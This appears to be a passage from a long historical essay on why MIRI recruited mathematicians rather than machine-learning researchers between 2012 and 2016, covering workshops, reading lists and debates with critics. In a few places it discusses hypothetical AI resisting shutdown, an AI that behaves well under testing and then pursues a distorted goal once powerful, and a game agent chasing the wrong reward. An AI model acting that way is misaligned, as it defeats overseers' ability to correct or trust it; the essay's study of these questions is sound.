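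Another reader complained about philosophy. He or she understood the plan as one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, surrounded by mathematicians, and asked how the others would catch his mistakes. This reader would have preferred an even split between philosophers and mathematicians, or recruits who each had a balance of skills. Muehlhauser promised a follow-up post that would cover these points. A different reader had the impression that the institute's leaders treated mathematical and philosophical ability as almost the same. Someone else added that none of the leaders had any interesting achievement in mathematics. Yudkowsky had felt this gap himself and had planned to spend at least a year studying mathematics.

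The objection closest to the later argument about ML came from a reader who doubted that the team needed mathematicians. The reader argued that the Wright brothers had needed little mathematics to fly and that their most powerful tool was a wind tunnel. He or she expected similar practical inventors to build AI, noted the growing number of mainstream approaches loosely inspired by the brain, and told the institute to attract the people who would otherwise build AI first. Others replied that a team without mathematicians might not recognise an essential idea when it appeared, citing public-key cryptography as a technology that began as pure mathematics. They added that the institute was in a hurry and that the mathematics it needed did not yet exist.

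AlexNet won its contest a few months later. The reader had argued from the history of invention and cited no results from neural networks, but the guess about who would build advanced AI has held up well. Muehlhauser may still have been right to want mathematicians. He thought safety required new mathematics, which could be true even if engineers built the AI. But the institute had heard the case for experimenters by the summer of 2012.

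Hardly anyone in the discussion mentioned machine learning by name. In a side argument about whether the team needed psychologists, one reader suggested that "mathematics, physics or machine learning" would be much more useful for working out what humans want.

### Workshops as job trials

In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy with Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky describes the plan as gathering people who could map out the theoretical problems and finding the money to pay them. MIRI pursued this through research workshops. One of Muehlhauser's reasons for concentrating on technical research was that it attracted more intelligent people than strategy research did. He wanted the smartest people in the world working on both kinds of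 research. Steinhardt thought this was oversimplified. He said that people have different relevant skills, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

MIRI kept looking for mathematicians. In February 2014 it advertised for "math researchers" and told them to apply for a workshop first, rather than directly for the position (MIRI, 2014). In April it was still seeking a "math researcher" and invited curious academics to apply for workshops at any time (MIRI, 2014).

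The first hires came from the workshops of 2013. In March 2014 Muehlhauser told local supporters that Fallenstein and Soares would become full-time Friendly AI researchers, and that MIRI was starting to build its team. MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014) listed four new researchers. The other two worked part-time, Robby Bensinger writing up open problems with Yudkowsky and Katja Grace studying forecasting.

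Fallenstein had already contributed to several results, including some on the kind of cooperation FairBot shows. Soares had attended only one workshop. He recalls in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares* that he was still working at Google at the time and got the job offer soon afterwards. He wrote or co-wrote a dozen papers in the next year or so.

Neither hire followed the path Muehlhauser had sketched in 2012. When he introduced them, he described their work at the workshops or in preparation for them and did not mention contests. Soares had come from Google, the company Muehlhauser had feared would take people away.

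Workshops had an advantage over medals as a way to judge candidates, because MIRI could watch people attempt the actual research. They also favoured people whose skills the research already used. ML practitioners could apply, but a few days of logic at a whiteboard gave them no chance to show they could work out why a network would not train. MIRI could therefore end up with a team of theorists without ever deciding to turn ML researchers away.

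Muehlhauser also looked for recruits among engineers who wrote software for trains and aircraft and proved that, under certain conditions, the vehicles would not collide. He told his supporters that these engineers had much better intuitions about safety than "normal AI folk", although almost none of them were thinking about the longer term. He hoped that some would contribute to Friendly AI. They had practical experience of building systems, but he was interested in them because they proved things about their systems in advance.

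### What MIRI asked for in 2015

Malo Bourgon, then a programme management analyst at MIRI, described its hiring needs in a 2015 interview. The research team had just doubled, and MIRI did not plan to look actively for researchers over the next six months, though it expected to grow further and still wanted to hear from interested people. It wanted candidates who cared about its problems and had strong talent in mathematics and other quantitative subjects. An academic career would help by teaching them more mathematics but was not required. Bourgon encouraged people to pick the problem in MIRI's research guide that interested them most and learn the relevant mathematics, and said they did not have to understand the whole guide first.

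Recruitment had become gradual. A candidate might start by joining one of the independent study groups whose expenses MIRI paid, posting on its research forum or asking for help with a thesis. They usually had to attend a MIRI workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area next, then perhaps did some paid contract work before taking a full-time job. Bourgon urged more people to try the problems, whereas Yudkowsky had earlier written a page to frighten them off.

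Bourgon also invited people interested in type theory to get in touch. Type theory is a branch of logic that classifies mathematical objects and expressions, and some programming languages use it to check proofs. The following March, MIRI advertised for a programmer to write programs that could prove theorems about similar programs. *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016) asked for experience of functional programming, a style close to mathematics, and preferably knowledge of proof-checking languages such as Agda, Coq or Lean.

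Bourgon did not mention machine learning among the things a researcher should know, although "other quantitative subjects" could include it. FHI explicitly asked for machine learning that winter. MIRI had told its donors about the ML backgrounds of its 2015 recruits, but it did not ask the next candidates for ML experience.

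## The case that skills shaped the research

The skills explanation holds that the mathematicians and philosophers of the AI risk community would have produced proofs and concepts whatever they believed about future AI, because people choose problems they can make progress on. Suppose everyone at MIRI had decided in January 2014 that advanced AI would come from deep learning and that only experiments on neural networks could make it safe. If the explanation is right, their papers for the next year or two would have looked much the same, because nobody there had enough practice to run the experiments well.

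Skills could have shaped the research without anyone being biased. A logician may do more good by proving a modest theorem than by running bad experiments, even if good experiments would have been better than either.

### Problems a researcher can do

*The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), by the sociologist Joan Fujimura, draws on her idea from the year before that scientists look for "doable" problems. She interviewed cancer researchers and observed university and company laboratories. To complete a project, scientists had to bring together money, laboratory space, staff, skills, techniques, materials and an audience for the results. A scientist who lacked one of these could do little with an important question. Until the mid-1970s, for example, nobody had the technology to test theories of cancer at the level of molecules. Geneticists studying the role of genes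 in cancer worked instead with inbred mice and transplanted tumours.

A problem's difficulty therefore depends on who attempts it. A new mathematics PhD could start on one of MIRI's open problems with a whiteboard and their existing training. The same person would have had to learn how to train an agent before studying why one circles a lagoon instead of finishing a boat race.

Jacob Steinhardt described a similar habit among computer scientists in a January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser (notes published in MIRI, 2014). Researchers in program analysis, who study how to check that software behaves as required, were already fairly good at proving that a program met formal requirements. Writing requirements that match what people want is much harder. Steinhardt said the field would be very happy to see progress on this, but few people worked on it because they knew it was hard and saw no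 good approach. "People tend to work on what they can evaluate," he said, and he thought a good measure of progress would attract more of them. He also said that academics often recognise a problem as important but wait for better tools or turn to a related problem.

If researchers generally behave like this, MIRI's choice of problems needs no special explanation. But the scientists in Fujimura's study faced pressures that MIRI mostly did not. A tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders would refuse a project if told to expect no progress for five years, and university scientists had to keep publishing to build a career. MIRI was funded by donations, and its researchers presumably did not need to publish journal articles regularly to keep their jobs. It should have been freer than most laboratories to spend a couple of years learning something new.

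### The cost of changing field

Changing field has drawbacks even for people who are willing to learn. *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, finds that new work has less impact the further it departs from a researcher's earlier work. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside review of the study under an earlier title, the reviewer praises the data but suggests other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also thinks that the study neglects the benefits of changing direction, and questions its use of journals instead of fields.

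The result fits the skills explanation only loosely. Nearly everyone who took up AI risk before 2017 had already changed field, some more than once, so the prospect of a penalty had not stopped them from moving. At most it could have influenced where they went, since agent foundations was a much shorter move than deep learning for someone with a doctorate in mathematics. Also, MIRI wanted progress on a problem that almost no academics were working on, and a paper's impact on other academics is a poor measure of that progress. An organisation that believed experiments were necessary might reasonably have accepted a few years of mediocre ones.

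### Judging people whose work one cannot do

An organisation can hire people who already have the skills instead of retraining its staff, but it then has to judge the candidates. A logician can usually tell from a few pages whether a candidate's proof works and whether the idea behind it is any good, but would struggle to tell whether a failed training run showed poor judgement or bad luck. After hiring, a research director who can't assess experimental work still has no good way to decide which experiments to continue.

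MIRI's October 2013 conversation with three of its critics shows how hard MIRI found it to judge outsiders. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Karnofsky says he called the meeting because he often talked with Steinhardt and Amodei about MIRI's strategy and they tended to think it was bad. According to MIRI's summary of the disagreements (2014), Karnofsky was then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford.

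Karnofsky asked Yudkowsky what skills he had that academics lacked. Yudkowsky said he didn't really know, and that if the skills had been clear enough to write down, he would have turned them into exercises. The one he could name was trying to break your own scheme after inventing it, as people in computer security do. He said people who invented schemes for Friendly AI hardly ever asked how their own might fail. He thought Fallenstein, who had spent many weeks on MIRI's problems, might be starting to acquire the skill, but he would need to see evidence before believing that anyone else was.

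Steinhardt replied that Yudkowsky seemed to be judging people by whether they agreed with things he considered obvious. He advised MIRI to ignore the quality of newcomers' proposals for at least their first 100 hours and to look for more general abilities. He said it would be just as unreasonable to compare Yudkowsky with a random ML researcher on how well each could implement an algorithm, since Yudkowsky had spent no time on that skill. Amodei objected that all Yudkowsky's evidence came from Friendly AI, a field whose value was part of the dispute.

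Yudkowsky granted that it could look that way from outside. But his standard would have excluded most newcomers of any background, so by itself it explains why the team was small better than why it was mathematical. Mathematicians had an advantage because they could get round the standard by proving something useful at a workshop.

### Mathematicians or AI researchers

Karnofsky drew on Steinhardt's doubt about mathematicians to compare two ways MIRI could find more people: interesting mathematicians in its work, or pursuing academics in Steinhardt's field. He recommended that MIRI spend more time with Steinhardt, the people Steinhardt knew and others who worked on AI, and rely less on what he saw as a strategy of "whatever academics we can get to pay attention to us". He thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team Yudkowsky had trained, and needed a whole field like string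 theory.

Muehlhauser was puzzled, because he saw engaging academics as a large part of his job. He suggested that he and Steinhardt might disagree only about which people in AI to approach. Steinhardt thought the disagreement was about mathematicians versus everyone else.

Karnofsky was describing MIRI from outside, but if he was right, its mix of skills depended partly on who happened to listen. That in turn depended on what MIRI had to talk about. Yudkowsky had recently given a lecture at MIT, and the researcher he mentioned talking to there worked on type theory.

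In a long exchange at the end of the meeting, Yudkowsky and Steinhardt, who had different training, understood the same problem differently. Yudkowsky proposed designing an agent that rewrites its own code but keeps a working shutdown button. Steinhardt generalized this to taking any algorithm and building a program that runs it at no less than half its original speed but stops whenever a certain input becomes 1. To a computer scientist, this is a neat and probably solvable problem. Yudkowsky found it uninteresting because it described the machine the agent ran on, and the agent could build itself another. He wanted an agent that had a reason to resist shutdown, such as one trying to build the highest possible stack of red blocks, but still would not put its hand in front of the button.

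Steinhardt became uneasy with the phrase "rational agent", which he thought assumed too much about what an AI would be like. He was certain that researchers in program verification had solved minor variations on the simpler problem, but less sure about the case where the agent also had to maximise something. By the end he said he understood the problem Yudkowsky cared about, but thought several others had to come first. His training probably influenced where he started, but a course in logic would not have settled their remaining disagreement about what future AI would look like and which problem to tackle next.

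### The Löbian obstacle

The best evidence for the skills explanation concerns the Löbian obstacle, one of MIRI's main technical problems of the time. It arises when an AI wants to build a successor and prove beforehand that the successor will be safe. Suppose that both reason in the same formal system, and that the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The first AI cannot foresee every action, so it needs to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. In the notation used for FairBot, it needs to prove □S → S for every statement S. But by Löb's theorem, the system can prove □S → S only if it can prove S itself. The AI can therefore guarantee only conclusions it could have proved on its own, which defeats the purpose of building something more capable. It could give the successor a weaker formal system that it can prove reliable, but then each generation has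 to be weaker than the one before.

Steinhardt assumed that MIRI worked on this obstacle because any safe AI would have to overcome it. He had heard Yudkowsky say several times that the obstacle was not a big one, and each time had taken him to mean a small obstacle that MIRI still had to get past. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky said that was not the reason, since the obstacle might have a simple solution that nobody had noticed, or designers might eventually build AI in a way that never ran into it. He valued it because it was "crisp and mathy" and other people could work on it. He found it extremely hard to identify a piece of the Friendly AI problem that he could hand to anyone else.

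MIRI picked a leading problem because people could work on it, and the people it had in mind were good at mathematics. Steinhardt preferred a problem he had heard from Christiano, which was how an AI with unlimited computing power could find out what it is supposed to want if it does not know at the start. Yudkowsky said he could state other things that nobody knew how to do even with infinite computing power, but none were as crisp.

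The same remarks are also consistent with a deliberate plan. Yudkowsky believed that a very capable AI would modify itself, and he wanted to understand how it could reason reliably about its own reasoning. The Löbian obstacle gave him a specific problem to start with. He thought the obstacle itself would quite possibly turn out to be irrelevant, but that self-modification was much less likely to be the wrong thing to study. On this account, he chose the area because of his view of AI, and considered ease of work only when deciding where in that area to begin.

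Yudkowsky also had a reason for wanting crisp problems that was unrelated to his own abilities. He would not rely on other researchers to formalise them. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in ordinary English would be enough, since academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky was glad when someone could do that, but he expected MIRI to have to solve 50 or 80 per cent of a problem before others could take over. Before giving the Löbian obstacle to others, he and a colleague had tried to make sure that they could not easily finish it themselves.

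Researchers in any field want a problem definite enough to start on. For an ML researcher, that usually means something measurable, such as a score on a shared test, and a theorem to prove would seem less natural. Even if looking for crisp problems was a sound plan, Yudkowsky's skills may have influenced which problems looked crisp to him.

### What Muehlhauser said about comparative advantage

Three months later, in the conversation that MIRI summarised, its director, Muehlhauser, came closer than Yudkowsky to endorsing the skills explanation. He thought that program synthesis, in which a computer generates software to meet a specification, might be even more likely to help than MIRI's work on decision theory, though he was not very sure. He also described MIRI's choice of topics as "in part due to comparative advantage", meaning that MIRI chose them partly because of its relative strengths.

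That is a significant admission, but it is only weak evidence about ML. Program synthesis is also a formal subject, and switching to it would not have required anyone to train a neural network. Muehlhauser also left it alone because it already received far more investment than Friendly AI. A small organisation with excellent programmers might have made the same decision.

He also reported a difference among workshop participants that skills cannot explain. Some asked how an AI would use a result, while others treated the problems as interesting puzzles. The second group could work all day on something that sounded close to MIRI's concerns and produce nothing MIRI could use. People who had the AI problem in mind made by far the most new progress. Assuming the two groups were about equally good at mathematics, their beliefs about its purpose determined which mathematics they did. Skills might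 still explain why the work was mathematical at all.

Steinhardt's own suggestions also complicate that, because he was a critic of MIRI who knew ML well, yet he did not respond to the safety problem with a list of experiments. He was a computer science student who doubted that logical approaches would scale up to human-level AI. When Muehlhauser asked him in early 2014 which problems he would steer researchers towards, he first suggested turning intuitive requirements into formal specifications, and then developing more flexible methods of verification, which might mix logic with probability. He suggested tools for interpreting learned systems only later, after Muehlhauser had raised the subject.

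### Did lack of practice shape beliefs?

A more ambitious version of the argument is that lack of practice affected what people believed as well as what they could do. Someone who has never trained a neural network may underestimate what networks can do, and so find mathematical approaches more promising.

At the October 2013 meeting, a year after AlexNet, Yudkowsky said neural networks were still around "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered that they were the hottest thing around. The exchange is damaging, but less so in context, because Yudkowsky was talking about an older enthusiasm for networks that nobody understood. He considered deep belief networks, a layered type then in fashion, to be something separate, and he knew that researchers inspected their inner units to see what categories they had formed. Steinhardt called deep belief networks a new brand of neural network. Yudkowsky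 had evidently read about recent work but misjudged how it fitted into the field.

An earlier exchange in Open Philanthropy's transcript may be more revealing. Steinhardt mentioned research in which an expert drives a car and a program works out what the driver must be trying to achieve. A smooth road with good grip might count as very good, a bumpy one as less good, and leaving the road as terrible. Yudkowsky said he had not heard of this as a type of reinforcement learning. This research was arguably the closest work in ML to his own question of how an AI could learn human values, and someone who went to ML conferences would probably have known about it. Once Steinhardt had explained it, however, Yudkowsky quickly found its main limitation, which was that the researchers had already told the program which roads were slippery, whereas he wanted a system that could form such concepts itself.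 Steinhardt agreed that the method came nowhere near solving the general problem.

Outsiders have recently made the broader accusation. One critic, who has worked near ML on and off since the 1990s, thinks that MIRI's papers of the 2010s repeated the old mistake of believing that the inner workings of intelligence can be made mostly legible. The papers reminded the critic of Cyc, a long-running project to build AI out of hand-written facts and logical rules. The critic argues that researchers who worked with images and sound were the first to recognize the mistake, because their data was so obviously a mass of numbers, and that anyone can learn the same lesson in a year by attaching a camera and a gripper to a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot's best understanding of what is in front of it will be a set of probabilities, such as one for an apple and another for a drinks can, and calculating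 them will always involve steps that nobody can read.

That is a plausible account of what practice teaches, but the critic based this impression of MIRI largely on the abstracts of its papers. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had attacked Cyc and similar projects for years and favoured a probabilistic approach. The critic accepted the correction about Cyc but kept a milder complaint about MIRI's work. By the critic's own account, some of the cleverest scientists who ever lived had made the same mistake, often for a decade or more. In the 1980s, many computer vision researchers treated seeing as a branch of applied mathematics, even though they had experience with images.

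The 2013 transcript also shows that MIRI expected ML to matter. Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI worked on something else because it thought a safe system would have to be built differently from the ground up. Yudkowsky called logic a bad fit for describing the outside world. He expected an AI to reason about its surroundings with probabilities, and wanted something like proof only for the part that controls changes to the system itself.

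Yudkowsky lacked practical experience, but he made a better forecast than Steinhardt and Amodei about how hard it would be to examine the internal state of an AI built to answer questions, which is an important question. Steinhardt and Amodei thought it should not be too hard. Steinhardt argued that people have to debug a system to get it working, so they are bound to understand it to some degree. Yudkowsky expected researchers to look for performance first and to make their systems only partly transparent afterwards. Deep learning has developed much more as Yudkowsky expected. Steinhardt had learned something true from experience about the systems of 2013, but it was a poor guide to much larger ones.

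### Skills can be learned

A shortage of skills can explain what a group does in a given month, but it is a weaker explanation over several years, because people can study and organisations can hire. Fujimura found that scientists who wanted to adopt a new technique might lack the money, time or skills, and that a laboratory that changed direction had to learn new methods, hire staff and buy equipment. Yet cancer researchers did change direction, in large numbers. In 1983 the US National Institutes of Health counted 54 projects on oncogenes, normal genes that have turned into cancer genes, and gave them $5.5 million. By 1987 there were 648 projects with $103.2 million. Some of the increase may reflect relabelling, since the agency had introduced the category only in 1983, but established researchers did take up the subject. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York moved from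 immunology to molecular biology and replaced its leadership with molecular biologists.

Fujimura attributes the speed of this change to a package of techniques and theory. Molecular biologists had made their techniques for manipulating DNA standard enough for other scientists to use, and newcomers knew from the oncogene theory what to look for. In 2014, AI safety had methods from deep learning, but nobody had yet published a convincing list of experiments that would bear on the dangers of advanced AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came closer to such a list in June 2016. Until then, an ML practitioner who joined MIRI would have had to invent the experiments as well as run them. A lack of doable problems for people with ML skills may therefore explain part of what looks like a lack of skills.

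Individual careers also suggest that moving into machine learning was not very hard. Amodei was still in biophysics at the time of the October 2013 meeting but had moved to Baidu by March 2015. Soares already had a computer science degree, so ML was probably closer to his training than the mathematical logic he learned for MIRI.

The people MIRI hired influenced what it studied. When Taylor, one of the recruits with ML training, began leading a second research programme in 2016, a colleague described it as a natural consequence of hiring researchers with their own perspectives and denied that MIRI had changed its strategy. But MIRI's researchers had spent the previous three years learning difficult new material, mostly mathematics. Although they may have had little choice in 2013 but to work with the skills they had, by the end of 2015 those skills partly reflected what they had thought worth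 learning.

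## The case that the view of the problem chose the skills

MIRI's leaders also had an argument for hiring mathematicians based on their beliefs about AI. If they acted on it, they would have wanted the same recruits even if many ML practitioners had applied. According to *So You Want to Save the World*, posted before MIRI changed its name, "mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers" must save the world by solving technical problems in those subjects before superintelligence arrives.

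### From self-rewriting to mathematics

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser gave the parts of the argument in different places over about a decade. In order, its steps are:

1. A very capable AI will rewrite its own code many times, and it must keep its goals through every rewrite.
2. Testing cannot establish that it will.
3. Its designers must therefore build safety in from the ground up.
4. Nobody yet has the mathematics for such a design.
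5. The people to hire are therefore mathematicians.

Yudkowsky worried that the small risks of rewriting an AI would accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent probability p of damaging the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive n rewrites is (1 − p)ⁿ. Yudkowsky imagined a billion rewrites. If the risk is one in a million each time, the chance of survival is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. He therefore thought that people who gave their rough safeguards a 40 per cent chance of working had not thought the problem through far enough to see that the chance was close to nil.

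In a 2005 message that Muehlhauser quotes in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Yudkowsky pointed out that if a formal system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the extra steps do not add separate chances of failure. He hoped that something like proof would be possible for an AI rewriting its own code, since the rewriting happens inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world.

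The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the risk stays roughly constant. If the first rewrite carried a 1 per cent risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 2 per cent however many there were. An AI that kept getting better at checking its successors might follow that pattern, but its designers would need some reason to expect this before they switched it on. The AI also might not notice damage to its own goals. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, so "reality bites back", as Yudkowsky put it at the October 2013 meeting, but an AI whose goals have shifted by a tenth doesn't get wrong predictions that would alert it to the change.

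Steinhardt asked at the same meeting why statistical testing would not be enough. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky says he would trust such testing completely for repeated draws from the same barrel. But the behaviour of a weak AI under test and the behaviour of a superintelligent one are not draws from the same barrel. His example was an AI that wants people to smile and can manage it only by making them happy. Its programmers watch it produce happiness 10,000 times. When it becomes powerful enough to make smiles directly, it covers everything with smiley faces. The programmers had misunderstood the AI, which had understood the difference between a smile and happiness.

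Steinhardt and Amodei thought this AI sounded badly broken. Steinhardt said the world changes all the time, so a system that could not cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. The boat-racing agent that OpenAI described three years later partly supports both sides. It pursued the wrong goal very competently, as Yudkowsky feared an AI would, but in a video game, where the researchers could see the mistake and correct the score.

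Muehlhauser argued for building safety in from the start largely by comparing AI with other engineering. He told the meeting that autopilot software has a very different architecture from software that only has to solve problems with little design effort. In a talk to supporters in March 2014, he reported that the engineers who write such software all knew better than to try "slapping on a safety module near the end". Yudkowsky's reason was more specific to AI. He argued that designers who begin with a safe overall plan know where they can be careless. For example, a component that only proposes proofs can work in any way, provided that it cannot break out and something else checks the proofs. But if designers begin with a large system assembled from whatever worked, they do not know which parts affect its goals, and he saw little hope of adding a safe plan afterward.

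The argument for new mathematics was that people could say little about such a plan precisely. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* says there are "theoretical prerequisites" for designing a smarter-than-human system that shares human interests, beyond those for designing one that doesn't. Muehlhauser wanted researchers to turn philosophical questions about self-reference and decisions into mathematical ones and then solve them. His precedents were von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice and Claude Shannon's theory of information. When a reader objected to his claim that this would take "new fundamental math", he deleted the word "fundamental".

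Muehlhauser did not think a proof could guarantee that an AI was safe. His 2013 article is mostly about how proofs of security fail. In 1979, for example, Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a chosen message could break it much more easily. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 a group published a digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of security, and two years later others broke it. MIRI hoped at most to prove things about what an AI was trying to do. Nobody could have proved that the chess computer Deep Blue would beat Garry Kasparov, but someone who inspected its code could have seen that it was searching for winning positions. Muehlhauser also suggested that perhaps only the top layer of an AI, which controls the rest, would need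 to be built so that things could be proved about it.

Yet he summed up MIRI's message about unproved systems as "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." His examples show only that systems with proofs can fail, and that proofs add confidence when they hold. The stronger claim depends on Yudkowsky's argument about accumulating risk, which assumes that the risk never falls.

### Safety from the ground up

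The claim that safety must come from the ground up matters most in deciding whom to hire. Someone who accepted all the arguments about rewriting and testing, but not this claim, could still conclude that they should join the people building ML systems and make those systems safer. The claim gives even a person who expects ML to produce the first human-level AI a reason to work on something else.

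Muehlhauser, with his "massive kluge of machine learning", was such a person. Yudkowsky did not object to ML as a component either. Amodei asked him whether, if Google used statistical learning to build and release a visual system as good as a human's, he would put it into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, provided that its designers understood the learning algorithm and that it only formed beliefs and did not make decisions. He said much the same of nearly all the ML of the time, although he would worry more about the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon.

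This helps to explain why MIRI kept its priorities as deep learning succeeded. AlexNet and AlphaGo were strong evidence that neural networks worked, but little evidence that anyone could make a powerful network safe after building it. A person who held MIRI's view could therefore watch AlphaGo win in March 2016, become more worried, and go back to theoretical work.

The ground-up claim was also the one that MIRI's critics at the meeting rejected. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it to a system. Building it in from the start would need the least technical work, but someone would have to persuade AI developers to do it. Amodei asked whether designers who put together 80 modules like Lego bricks would have to think about the system's goals at the lowest level, and if so, why. Yudkowsky's answer depended heavily on self-modification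 and on a sudden jump in ability. Speed also mattered in the online argument about rough safeguards, where a reader said they would be useless if AI went from human level to far beyond it almost at once, but might hold long enough for others to finish something better if the change were gradual.

The plan also had a practical weakness. If a jumble of ML was the easiest route to human-level AI, people who cared less about safety would probably take it first. Yudkowsky told the meeting that he had never had much hope of handing a set of results to some random AI project 30 years later, just before it destroyed the world. He was counting on a project that had taken the danger seriously from the beginning, and that project would have to get there first by a harder route. One critic imagined a company with a dangerous AI asking MIRI for safety features and being told that MIRI had nothing compatible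 with a finite system.

### Two reading lists

MIRI's advice to would-be researchers reflected this view of the problem. In *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (Helm, 2013), MIRI's Louie Helm recalls first assuming that Friendly AI was mostly a programming problem, but writes, "As it turns out, it's actually mostly a math problem." Helm and some of MIRI's interns chose courses in 22 subjects from the catalogues of four leading universities.

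Helm's list of courses included machine learning, after linear algebra, several courses on probability and a good deal of logic. A general course on AI came next, but Helm warned that it contained no general AI algorithms and that students would then have to "go back to mathematics" and invent their own methods. Four courses in advanced logic and mathematics followed. Deep learning appeared only in a closing line of other things to look into.

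Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, started again in November 2014, and MIRI announced that the new guide replaced Helm's list.

| Subject | Helm's list, 2013 | Soares's guide, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory, logic, probability | Courses | Basic reading |
| Probabilistic graphical models | Absent | Basic reading |
| Machine learning | Course | Absent |
| AI in general | Course | Absent at first, then a textbook near the end |
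| Deep learning | Closing line | Absent |
| Algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum and parallel computing | Courses | Absent |
| MIRI's open problems | General pointer to its papers | Papers for each problem, roughly in order |

Soares told readers that MIRI's research was mainly mathematics, although many people expected software engineering or ML. When a reader asked why the AI books were gone, he said his list had a different purpose from Helm's. Helm had included subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, while Soares wanted only what a newcomer had to know to understand MIRI's current work. He left out machine learning, algorithms and quantum computing because he didn't consider them necessary for that.

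The change is therefore weak evidence of hostility to ML, especially since the new guide added probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another and are widely used by ML researchers. But the change does show that by late 2014 a person could reach the forefront of MIRI's research without learning any ML, and that MIRI was telling people so. Soares described the shortest path to a job there as studying the guide and then doing well at workshops. Someone who learned only what that path required would arrive knowing provability logic but no deep learning.

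### Shannon's chess program

One reader thought this was a serious mistake. This hobbyist was trying to build a general AI at home, and so claimed to be MIRI's nightmare scenario, but told Soares that MIRI's work was of no use to such a project. Every real AI program needs simplifications to run, and these might break the assumptions behind a theory of safety. A theorist who did not know which simplifications were normal could not guard against that.

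Soares answered with an analogy to chess. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfect chess, which nobody had yet shown to be possible. Soares argued that Shannon needed ingenuity and a good knowledge of computation to do this, but not the rules of thumb in the game-playing programs of the day. Going from there to Deep Blue took almost half a century and did require intimate knowledge of practical algorithms. Soares expected research on Friendly AI to reach a similar stage, at which knowing modern AI would be crucial, but wrote that "we just aren't there yet." He thought nobody could say exactly what "friendly" meant, even for a machine with unlimited computing power, and that it made little sense to discuss practical designs until someone could.

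The analogy helps Soares less than it seems to, because Shannon worked on the ideal and practical versions of the problem together. His paper mentions perfect play mainly to set it aside as impractical. Most of the paper is about how a real machine could play well enough, using rough scores for material and position taken from human chess knowledge.

That was close to what the hobbyist recommended. A standard result is that search programs can be much quicker when they work from both ends. If there are b choices at each step and the goal is k steps away, searching forwards means examining about bᵏ possibilities. Searching from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet takes about 2bᵏᐟ². With ten choices and six steps, that is 2,000 possibilities instead of a million. The hobbyist wanted MIRI to look for a theory and for buildable designs at once, so that each search could guide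 the other. Soares replied that MIRI was still trying to find out what the target was and was not yet searching for a design.

Another reader, though sympathetic to Soares, pointed out that Shannon had at least known the rules of chess. If Shannon had looked for a way to win any game, including football and tag, he would probably have found nothing useful. Likewise, MIRI might spend years defining friendliness for agents that maximise a numerical measure of value, while practical AI researchers discovered that this was the wrong way to think about decisions. Soares took the possibility seriously, and in the same discussion he gave about a 15 per cent chance that the standard theory of such agents would prove inadequate.

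Soares also conceded that other approaches to Friendly AI would make much more use of existing AI, and mentioned that Stuart Russell and Nick Hay were exploring some. It would be nice to try several at once, he wrote, "but there are currently only three of us". So MIRI's view of the problem does not fully explain its shortage of ML practitioners. Soares thought his approach was one of the most promising but not the only reasonable one, and with three researchers MIRI had to choose. A larger institute with the same beliefs might have employed someone to work on an approach that made more use of existing AI.

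### An engineer learns logic

Soares had become a researcher through Helm's list. As a teenager he wanted to redesign society, and he decided against studying mathematics because he thought he would need charisma and political connections. He ended up writing software at Google. In *On saving the world* he describes coming across Yudkowsky's essays while researching a website about clear thinking. They persuaded him that he had overlooked much larger problems than bad government. He distrusted his change of mind and spent months reconsidering. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI's conclusions.

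He began studying on 11 August and over the next eighteen weeks worked through seven textbooks, finishing five, in slightly less than 500 hours of mornings, evenings and weekends. Two were on psychology and cognitive science, and he later thought them largely irrelevant to MIRI's research. The others were on category theory, set theory, model theory, computability and provability logic. MIRI invited him to the first two days of its December workshop, with the option of staying if things went well. They did, and he helped Fallenstein find a new result about agents that have to trust their successors. He became an unpaid research associate and kept his job at Google until MIRI hired him full-time in April 2014.

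Soares accepted MIRI's view in July and acquired the skills afterwards, so his agreement cannot have come from those skills in any simple way. He chose logic because MIRI's research used it, but he could have learned machine learning instead. He was a professional programmer at the company that had hired Geoffrey Hinton that same year, and Helm's list included ML. Five hundred hours would not have made him an expert in deep learning, but it would have been a decent start.

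Soares already had some relevant background, though. He had won regional mathematics competitions at school, taught himself the functional programming language Haskell and dabbled in type theory. By his own account, his interests had never strayed far from mathematical logic. Someone who disliked proofs might have read the same essays, agreed with them and gone to work on something else. That person would not appear among MIRI's researchers, so we can't tell from the people MIRI hired how often its view changed what people learned. Soares's case shows that it could, and that the learning took about four months of his spare time.

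### Which came first

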